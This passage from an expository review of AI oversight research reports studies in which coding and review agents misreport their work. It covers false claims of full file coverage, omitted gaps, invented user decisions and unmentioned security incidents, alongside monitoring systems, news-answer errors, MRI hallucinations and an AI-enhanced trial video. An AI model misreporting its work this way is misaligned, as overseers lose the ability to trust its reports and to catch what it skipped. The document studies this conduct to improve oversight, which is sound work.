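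The specialists deducted points for flaws such as invented content and misread studies. For correctness, reviews by their colleagues averaged 9.14 out of 10, compared with 9.12 for those by a system using Anthropic's Sonnet and 8.16 for those by a system using GPT-4o. The specialists could find faults and tell a weaker system from a stronger one, but the study had no independent count of the errors, so the number they missed is unknown. They also took great care, spending more than 120 hours on 200 assessments, an average of over 36 minutes each, whereas the manager in the billing example has ten minutes.

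### Which reasoning steps mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers can tell which sentences influenced later ones. Readers can easily take this text as an account of how the model reached its answer.

In one experiment, researchers took two models' written reasoning on school mathematics problems, deleted one sentence, and had the model rewrite a later target sentence. If the meaning changed, the target had depended on the deleted sentence. Eighty graduates then tried to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed the target. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither a scientific education nor frequent use of AI made a significant difference, and people who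 spent longer on a question did no better.

In one problem, a man runs several 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Without the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," the model went on to something else. The earlier sentence that gives the distance is a more natural choice, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the problem also gives the distance.

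This example also shows a weakness of the test, which measures what the model would have written next rather than what people usually mean by a reason. Someone who chose the sentence with the distance might still have understood the mathematics.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's effect on the final answer, which matters more to an overseer. They stopped the model just before a step, let it finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the step. The step's *advantage* is

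*A = Q − V*

where *V* is the probability of reaching that answer before the step and *Q* is the probability after it. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The two sentences looked equally important, but the first had no effect, while the second raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

Only about 2% of the steps in the main test changed the probability by more than 0.1. In this study, AI models rather than people had to find those steps. The best model without special training scored far below what the measurements allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half the achievable score when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% of it when the answer was right. Even a trained reader therefore seems able to judge only part of a step's importance from its wording.

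A step with no advantage can still be necessary. If the model would almost always have done the same calculation at that point, writing it down does not change the probability of the answer, even though the answer depends on the calculation. But a step can also have no advantage because the answer was already determined before the model wrote it. Du and colleagues gave a small model questions about who was in the wrong in a dispute, with and without a hint about the answer. Without the hint, 58% of responses contained at least one step that changed the probability by more than 0.1, compared with 15% with the hint. In most of the other hinted responses, an overseer would have been reading an argument for an answer that the hint had already determined.

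## Audits of AI agents' reports against their logs

Researchers can tell from an agent's log whether it opened a file, but they can't easily tell whether a sentence in a model's reasoning affected its answer. They have checked agents' reports against the agents' logs, both on tasks the researchers designed and in real development work.

### Five reviews that the agents could have finished

In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench, a test made up of five review tasks. They planted defects in the tasks, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

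| Task | Files to review | Planted defects | Share of the smallest model's context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | 3.5% |
| Review of a company's server configuration | 100 | 1 | 10.7% |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 4 | 20.0% |
| Check of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | 76.2% |
| Planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | 26.7% |

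The last column uses the smallest *context window*, the amount of text a model can process at once, among the commercial models. All the tools worked, and no prompt encouraged cheating. The prompts required each agent to explain how it had scoped its review, which gave an agent that had skipped files an obvious place to disclose it.

The researchers ran eight commercial models in their makers' command-line programs and four open-weight models in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. That gave 1,140 runs.

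A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. If a keyword search returned one such line from a 300-line file, the agent could claim to have read the whole file without being counted as overclaiming. Among the runs that got credit for reading every file, 17.8% had seen less than half of the lines.

The researchers used the log to identify which files an agent had missed. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then classed each incomplete run as an admission, an omission or an overclaim. The researchers had it judge each of these runs eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the runs, and most disagreements were between omission and overclaim. Repetition shows only whether the verdicts are consistent, not whether they are accurate, but the judge's task was fairly simple because it already had the list of unopened files.

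### What the agents reported

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed full coverage (52.8%) or did not mention the unopened files (27.5%).

| Model | All files opened | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
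| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
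| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |

The models misled in very different ways. Grok rarely made an explicit false claim, but it left the gap out of more than half its reports, and those reports would have left a manager no better informed. If only explicit false claims counted, Grok would rank as the most honest model.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all "in full". GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but compiling a file does not show the agent its contents. The report omitted that the agent had not opened 85 of the modules, and a reader could easily think it had read every one. Claude Opus 5 wrote in one run that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling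 you".

These rates probably don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large and spread the evidence over many files partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker.

In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) found less misreporting on shorter tasks. Parikh ran 14 combinations of model and software on six small coding jobs, three times each, and counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, did not mention a destructive command it had run, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Most combinations never did any of these things. The worst, Google's Gemini CLI, did at least one of them in 5 of its 18 runs. With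 only three runs per job, the test could easily miss a rare behaviour, but the results suggest that misreporting is much more common on long, tedious work.

### What the false claims hid

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that did not mention the gap in their coverage missed 42.0%.

Agents that admitted the gap missed 76.8% of the defects, more than any other group, partly because many admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. So unread files, rather than false claims of coverage, make a review worse. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence, and 1.8% of the others. An overclaim still matters because it gives the manager no reason to send anyone to look at the remaining files, whereas after an admission the manager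 knows that someone still has to.

Agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the defects, so an agent's true statement that it opened every file is weak evidence that the files are free of defects.

### Sharing the work among subagents

An agent can split a review among *subagents*, helper agents that each read some of the files and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested this in another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models. They required subagents in half of the runs and forbade them in the other half. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

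| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews with unopened files | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of those reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46% | 31% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty. The conclusion about honesty is right for the reviews that remained incomplete, but more reviews were complete with subagents, so a manager would still have received about a third fewer misleading reports.

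The rise in the fourth row may come from lead agents repeating subagents' false claims without having the evidence against them. A lead agent receives what its subagents write back, but not necessarily a record of which files they opened. If a subagent skips ten files and reports that it has finished, the lead agent may repeat that claim. Smyth and colleagues note that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

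### Reports from real development sessions

Yang and colleagues avoided artificial tasks by using SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers had agreed to log. They drew 500 sessions at random and took at most one report from each, which gave them 435 reports of work. One researcher compared each report with the log up to that point, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the evidence contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

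By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 two and 57 three or more.

Yang and colleagues used a different sample to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. They started from examples of inaccurate reporting that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had labelled in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, and kept the cases in which a developer had challenged a claim and the agent had then conceded. They sorted 339 claims into four categories, which can overlap.

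| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when the folder contained 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent explained that a tool prints no closing message in trial runs, and the user produced a trial run with that message |
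| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was already part of a proposed change, which the project had accepted an hour before the fix existed |

Agents had often done real work in these cases. For instance, the 225 tests did pass, but their results could not show where the changes had gone. An overseer who spot-checks a report by confirming that the tests ran would find nothing wrong.

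The categories cover errors that a developer noticed and an agent admitted, so the proportions may differ among all errors. A developer who reads that a feature works will soon find out if it doesn't, but may never discover that an explanation of why something broke is wrong. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all false claims than of the ones categorized here.

After a challenge, dealing with the problem took a median of three more messages from the developer and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases were much longer. The times understate the delay because they leave out the pauses before the developer's messages, but they also include time the agent would have needed anyway to finish work it had wrongly reported as done. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in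 these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions, although the failing software probably annoyed them as much as the false report did.

### An automatic check

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, to check each claim in a report against the log, guided by the four categories. For comparison, they gave the model the same report and log and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

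| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims. In one report that only FaithDetector flagged, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but its page loaded more items only when the user pressed a button.

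The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. More than a third of the reports contained an error, but the detector's scores imply that only about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful.

An overseer who checked only the claims the detector flagged would miss about one unfaithful claim in eight. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers excluded claims they could not settle from the log, and their labels, as they acknowledge, may share errors with the detector. Some of the detector's false alarms occurred because it was too strict. For example, it flagged the claim that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had checked afterwards that the file existed, although the command normally creates it.

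### Percentages of different things

Published rates of misreporting by agents range from under 2% to over 80%, largely because they are percentages of different things.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | Reviews with unopened files | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | All reviews | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with an unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports | 37.2% |
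| Tang and colleagues | Cases of inaccurate self-reporting | Visible objections by developers | 22.6% |
| Mittal and colleagues | Complaints about actions the agent never took | Complaints about how agents handled a task | 10.3% |
| Transluce | Sessions with severe overselling | Sessions | 1.8% |

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions and used an AI model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. In about 3,640 of these, the agent had misreported the state of its own work. Even if each came from a different session, they would have occurred in less than 18% of the sessions. But the method misses false reports that developers believed, because they had no reason to object.

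Misreporting can also make up a larger share of objections without becoming more common. If 23 of every 100 objections concern misreporting, and the other 77 fall by a third because agents improve at everything else, misreporting's share rises to about 31% even though agents misreport as often as before. Tang and colleagues found that objections became rarer overall between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share about misreporting grew. This growth was not statistically significant within either code-editor or command-line sessions, the two kinds they studied, so some of it may come from the increasing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting made up a larger share of objections.

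Complaints on Reddit are further removed from the frequency of false reports. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from communities that discuss AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of *delegation failures*, in which an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They sorted these into 23 types in seven groups:

- misrepresenting actions, tools, sources or the state of the system
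- overstepping or misjudging the agent's authority
- breaking social norms, for example by flattering the user
- satisfying a measure of success while missing its purpose
- departing from instructions or plans
- wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time
- exposing private information

Reports of actions that the agent never took made up 10.3% of the descriptions. One user learned that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed them all.

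Mittal and colleagues used Reddit to find as many types of failure as possible, not to measure how common each one is. They then surveyed 73 experienced users, and the types that most respondents had encountered were not the ones that came up most often on Reddit. Respondents also tended to rate failures as more serious if they considered them harder to notice. They considered false reports of actions both serious and hard to notice, so complaints probably undercount them.

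The lowest rate in the table comes from the same collection of sessions that Yang and colleagues used. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce had an AI judge look for *overselling*, which means describing the work in a way that would leave a reasonable user with a better impression of it than the log supports. A case counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

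In one severe case, a planning tool that was supposed to ask the user questions returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented answers to all the questions and saved them in a file as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not log in to see the page. It had written the link and put the new version online, so its inference was reasonable, but it had not verified anything. Under Yang and colleagues' standard, such a claim could count as unfaithful, but Transluce's headline figure excludes it. An overseer needs Transluce's stricter count to estimate how often an agent causes a serious incident, but the broader count is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a sentence in a report without checking it.

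### The agents had the information

An agent that has skipped some files can still open them, and the record of its own commands shows that it hasn't. It can therefore either finish the review or admit that it is incomplete. In OverclaimBench, 152 reports admitted a gap, which shows that the models were able to do so. A lead agent may not know what its subagents skipped, but even when Smyth and colleagues forbade subagents, 80.7% of incomplete reviews were misleading.

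Agents also leave out things they have explicitly noticed. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where a planted file could take the place of a software library and run its own code. The planted code ran in 62 trials. The agents expressed awareness of a security risk in 46 of them, but mentioned the issue in only 13 final reports. Some of those 13 reports falsely denied that the code had run.

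Agents also give misleading reports on tasks other than programming. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests agents under pressure. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its request allowance during an email clean-up without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a Spotify playlist but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions.

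Models may forget what they did many steps earlier in a long context, which would explain some errors but fits the OverclaimBench results poorly. The security audit took up only 3.5% of the smallest context window, yet in one run Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files and reported that it had read the full source. Forgetting should also cause more errors in longer runs, but agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed full coverage about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. The amount of work may still explain why agents stop early.

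In another test, Smyth and colleagues removed length as a factor by giving a model a single defective proof to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. It may have recognized a familiar proof and described the version it expected. Models might make some false claims of coverage for a similar reason, describing the review that someone would normally have done instead of the one they did.

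Reporting conventions could encourage these overclaims. People who write that they have read every file have usually read them, so a model that imitates their reports may learn to make the claim without doing the reading. The incident reports that always named a cause would mislead an imitator in the same way. If so, naturalness conflicts with faithfulness in these cases, although the agent could remove the conflict by opening the files. Conventions also partly excuse omissions, since people seldom list what they haven't read. That excuse is weak here because the prompts asked about scope, and no convention allows an agent to claim it went through 240 proofs after opening one.

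Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for appearing to succeed, though they did not test this. They point out that OpenAI blamed the false claims of an earlier model, o3, on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. Other parts of their training may have continued to reward apparent success, or learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it skipped a tedious one.

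Differences between models suggest that training matters. The four open-weight models did the same tasks in the same software, yet 65% to 85% of their incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model. But these models also differ in size and design. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with graders who see the log for one copy and only the final report for the other.

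## Evidence from deployed systems and courts

The researchers who audited agents' reports opened the log behind every report in their samples. An organization that uses AI summaries every day can't do that, because the summaries are meant to save people from opening the records. Its error figures therefore depend on which records somebody chose to open.

### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer, and wanted to detect misuse such as spam and fraud. AI companies usually do this with classifiers that score each exchange separately. But a request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which produces fake clicks to defraud advertisers, and one exchange may not show which. Classifiers also tend to detect only the kinds of harm they were trained on.

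Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe a method that Anthropic added to its classifiers:

1. A model summarizes each exchange. It condenses up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred, recording what the user wanted, any real-world results and details such as the language.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a *usage summary*. This describes the kinds of use, analyses possible harms, assigns a level of harm and cites representative exchanges.
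3. A member of Anthropic's Safeguards team reads the usage summary. If it seems to indicate a violation, the reviewer opens the cited exchanges and a random sample of exchanges.

The second step can find patterns that don't show up in any single exchange. The model is also instructed to flag obviously harmful use outside the listed categories, which is how the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. However, the model in the second step receives only the first summaries, so it can't detect what they left out. A lead agent that relies on its subagents' reports has the same problem.

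The random sample in the third step matters because the model chooses its own citations. If it has wrongly concluded that someone runs a click farm, it will probably cite the exchanges that fit that conclusion.

### Which records the reviewers opened

Safeguards staff tested the first step by comparing summaries with the original exchanges. The exchanges came from real users and from internal red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to misuse a system. The raters judged whether each summary was accurate, meaning free of invented content, and complete. They could answer "Yes", "Mostly" for minor deficiencies, "Partially" for major ones, or "No" for misleading or missing critical information. They rated 96% of summaries at least "Mostly" accurate, which Sumers and colleagues counted as sufficient for judging harm, and 98% at least "Mostly" complete.

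The 96% includes summaries with small errors, so it isn't comparable with scores on leaderboards where one unsupported claim counts as a failure. The looser standard makes sense here, since a reviewer looking for fraud doesn't need to know exactly which menu the user opened. But at this rate, if a usage summary draws on 300 exchange summaries, about 12 of them will have serious inaccuracies. These errors hardly matter if the user clicked on advertisements all day, but they could matter if the abuse occurred in only three exchanges.

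The summaries in the test came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), a model from October 2024, and the figures may not hold for later versions of the system. Newer models are much more capable, but studies of document summaries found that more capable models are not always more faithful.

Usage summaries were harder to validate because their claims are more abstract. A rater can check "the user clicked on an advertisement" against one exchange, but "the user is running a click farm" depends on hundreds of exchanges and a judgement about their purpose. Anthropic therefore validated these summaries while using them, through the reviews in the third step. Sumers and colleagues report that the summaries were "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" in practice, but give no percentage.

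They also compared the harm levels with the reviewers' judgements, using *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real violations, and *recall*, the share of real violations that the system flags. The procedure they describe measures precision much better than recall. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are abusing the system, and the usage summaries raise suspicion about 15 of them and 5 innocent users. Reviewers open those 20 records and clear the innocent users, so they correctly measure precision as 75%. They never open the records of the other five abusers, so they calculate recall as 100% when it is really 75%.

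Reviewers who opened 200 of the other 980 records at random would have a 68% chance of finding at least one of the missed abusers. Sumers and colleagues object that human review of unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at this scale. Red-teaming is an easier check because the company already knows what its testers did. The most harmful behaviour the system detected came from known red-teamers, which is some evidence of good recall, but real abusers may hide their purpose in ways the testers did not think of.

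Anthropic still seems to use hierarchical summarization, which C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* lists among the company's monitoring tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including scams and surveillance. These cases show that the company's monitoring as a whole finds real abuse, but they don't show how many operations it missed.

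Anthropic also uses AI monitors to check how its own staff and systems use its models. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the monitors read all of one category of internal traffic, but only 25% of another and 5% of a third.

### News answers checked by journalists

In a large test of AI assistants, journalists evaluated answers whether or not anyone had complained about them, which avoided the problem of unopened records. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to the BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the study.

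The BBC/EBU report found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of the answers, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 20% contained hallucinated details or outdated information. Including minor problems, 81% of the answers had some issue, according to ASIS International.

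Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If the journalists judged equal numbers of answers from each assistant, the other three averaged about 35%.

These rates are far higher than those for summaries of a supplied article, but the task was harder. An assistant had to find sources, work out which were current, and attribute each claim to the right one. A wrong answer could therefore be a faithful summary of an old article. The study used real products, but its questions may not be typical of what the public asks. The judges worked for broadcasters, which have an interest in how assistants use their journalism, but their jobs also made them well placed to recognize a misattributed story.

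The sourcing errors matter for oversight because citations are a common remedy for unfaithful summaries. A citation helps a reader check a claim, but it also makes the claim look already checked. If nobody opens the source, a false citation probably makes an answer more plausible but no more faithful. Anthropic's procedure is stronger in this respect because its reviewers must open the cited exchanges before confirming a violation.

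The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025. On questions specific to the BBC, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU and its members have since pressed European and national regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, and they want to repeat the research regularly because the products change quickly (EBU, 2025).

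### False anatomy in brain scans

The journalists could look up the original stories, and Anthropic's reviewers could open the original exchanges. But a doctor reading a fast MRI scan has no fuller record to consult, because the scanner never collected one. Scanners gather data in lines at a fixed rate, so a faster scan collects fewer lines, and software reconstructs the image from them.

In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, researchers tested software that reconstructs brain images from incomplete MRI data. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2020) describes how they took complete scans and kept only a quarter or an eighth of the data. Eight groups submitted 19 sets of reconstructions. An automatic score called SSIM, which reaches 1 when two images are identical, measured how similar each reconstruction was to the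 image from the complete scan.

Six radiologists with 9 to 16 years of experience then reviewed the three best entries in each of three tracks. They ranked the entries on 18 cases by how well the images showed signs of disease. They had the complete scans for comparison and did not know which team had made which image.

Some reconstructions contained realistic anatomy that did not exist. One had a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another had a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with fluid. In other cases the software turned an abnormality into a normal structure, such as a vessel or one of the grooves in the brain's surface. Theorists have warned that invented details in a scan can resemble disease, but errors that hide an abnormality may be harder to catch, because they give the doctor nothing to investigate.

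In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM score also got the radiologists' best ranking, but the images with false anatomy still had high scores. SSIM measured similarity over the whole image, so a small false vessel could leave the score high. Meanwhile, one team lost about 0.3 points for making the empty background almost black, which has no clinical importance. Annotators who judge a summary by how well its sentences are supported on average can similarly overlook a decisive false sentence.

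All the finalists had trained their software to match the complete scans, and none had trained it mainly to look realistic, so these hallucinations don't demonstrate the trade-off between realism and accuracy. Minimizing error tends to produce blur, and the entries that worked from an eighth of the data did smooth away fine detail. The false structures probably came from imperfect training or unusual inputs, such as the staples. Software can therefore produce convincing false detail even when it is trained mainly for accuracy.

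The 18 cases were not a random sample, so they cannot show how often such errors occur. In 2019 the organizers had asked radiologists to rate overall image quality. In 2020 they asked instead about the signs of disease, on which a diagnosis depends, and this change is useful for judging summaries too. Several radiologists then said that none of the images in two of the tracks would be acceptable. One track used only an eighth of the data, and the other used scans from manufacturers whose machines were not in the training data. Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic test for hallucinations at the time. They recommended that, before using the software on patients, researchers confirm the results on scans that had actually been made faster.

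### An enhanced video in a murder trial

In court, an opposing party has a strong incentive to look for false detail. Joshua Puloka stood trial in Washington state for three murders in a 2021 shooting. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on a phone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the original video was already in evidence but was blurry and low-resolution. The defence wanted to show the jury a version sharpened with Topaz Video AI, and the prosecution objected.

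The defence's expert was a filmmaker with no forensic training. Resch reports in *When AI Invents the Pixels* that the expert did not know which videos the software had learned from or whether it used generative AI. The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so software had generated most of what the jury would see. The software had also removed information and altered shapes and colours.

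The objection also concerned how Topaz adds pixels. Forensic analysts enlarge videos too, but they use published formulas that calculate each new pixel from the recorded ones, and another analyst can repeat the calculation. Topaz fills in detail using patterns learned from other videos, and its makers keep the method secret.

In March 2024 the judge excluded the enhanced video for three main reasons. First, Washington courts admit a new scientific technique only if the relevant experts generally accept it. The judge decided that those experts were forensic video analysts, not commercial video makers, and that they had neither reviewed nor accepted the software. Second, the evidence did not meet the state's requirement that expert testimony be reliable and helpful. Third, its limited value did not justify the risk of misleading the jury and holding a "trial within a trial" about how the software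 worked. The judge wrote that the enhanced version "does not show with integrity what actually happened" and, Gizmodo reported, also warned of a "muddling of eyewitness testimony". The jury saw only the original video and convicted Puloka.

A jury may understand a sharp video better than a blurred one. Liu and colleagues' theorem allows for this, since restoration can help a viewer who would not make the best use of the degraded original. But according to Quinn Emanuel, the judge was also concerned that the enhanced version would capture the jury's attention. If it had, jurors might have relied most on its least reliable details.

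Resch cites the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, which links greater realism to greater uncertainty, as a reason to distrust enhanced video. The theorem supports a general suspicion but cannot be used to identify a false detail in a particular video. The judge did not need such a detail, because the defence had to prove that the method was reliable and could not. By contrast, most overseers of AI agents accept a summary unless someone finds a reason to doubt it, so errors that nobody looks for go unnoticed.

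### Rules for evidence made by AI

Puloka's lawyers presented the video through an expert, whose methods the court could examine. US federal rules are less clear about AI output presented without an expert, for instance by a witness who ran a facial recognition system but cannot explain how it works. The committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same standard of reliability as an expert's testimony.

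In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to advance its rule on AI evidence for the time being. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised draft for further study. A party would have to give notice of AI evidence and normally have an expert explain it, though in exceptional cases other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The accompanying note suggests that judges consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. An organization choosing a summarizer for its overseers could usefully ask the same questions.

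No version of Rule 707 could take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarizes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's alternative, which would extend the hearsay rules to statements by AI. Courts generally do not let a witness repeat what another person told them outside court, but no rule currently squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin's proposal would still admit some AI statements, because hearsay law already has ways of separating reliable statements from unreliable ones. Furman's report argues that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI, because the rule's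 remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. In Canada, Ontario's Civil Rules Committee is drafting its own rules on AI-generated evidence, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

Lawyers increasingly submit AI-enhanced videos, which some judges allow and others do not, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. The US has no readily available database of the videos used as evidence in its courts, according to another of the university's publications. Nobody can therefore easily count how often juries have seen enhanced footage, or how often it contained false detail that the other side failed to challenge.

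## Tests of ways to report evidence to overseers

The jury in the Puloka trial worked from the original video, but overseers seldom have time to read a whole log. An organization can, however, choose which parts of an AI's output they see. Google DeepMind tested the effect of this choice in a fact-checking experiment. Other researchers have tested links to evidence, confidence scores and second systems that check the first, though often without human readers.

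### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people from an online recruitment site to judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The sentences came from real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024, and trained fact-checkers had already determined which were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right for 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while individual raters without help averaged 75.1%.

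The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about. The AI was right about only 60.5% of these, and people did better. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 raters each, judged the sentences. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. In the debate condition, raters saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

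| What raters saw | Accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Reasoning or confidence, but no verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
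| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the display of search results and quoted evidence improved overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. "Worse" in the last column means over-reliance, where raters made more mistakes with the AI's help than without it when the AI was wrong. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in that row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong.

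If the rates in the table held elsewhere, showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict would work better than showing them only the evidence once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, however, accepting the AI's verdicts without consulting raters would work better than either.

The debate neither helped nor misled raters, who may have ignored it. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. Raters over-relied on the AI even when they could double their hourly pay by being at least 80% accurate. They still did worse when it showed them a wrong verdict with its reasoning.

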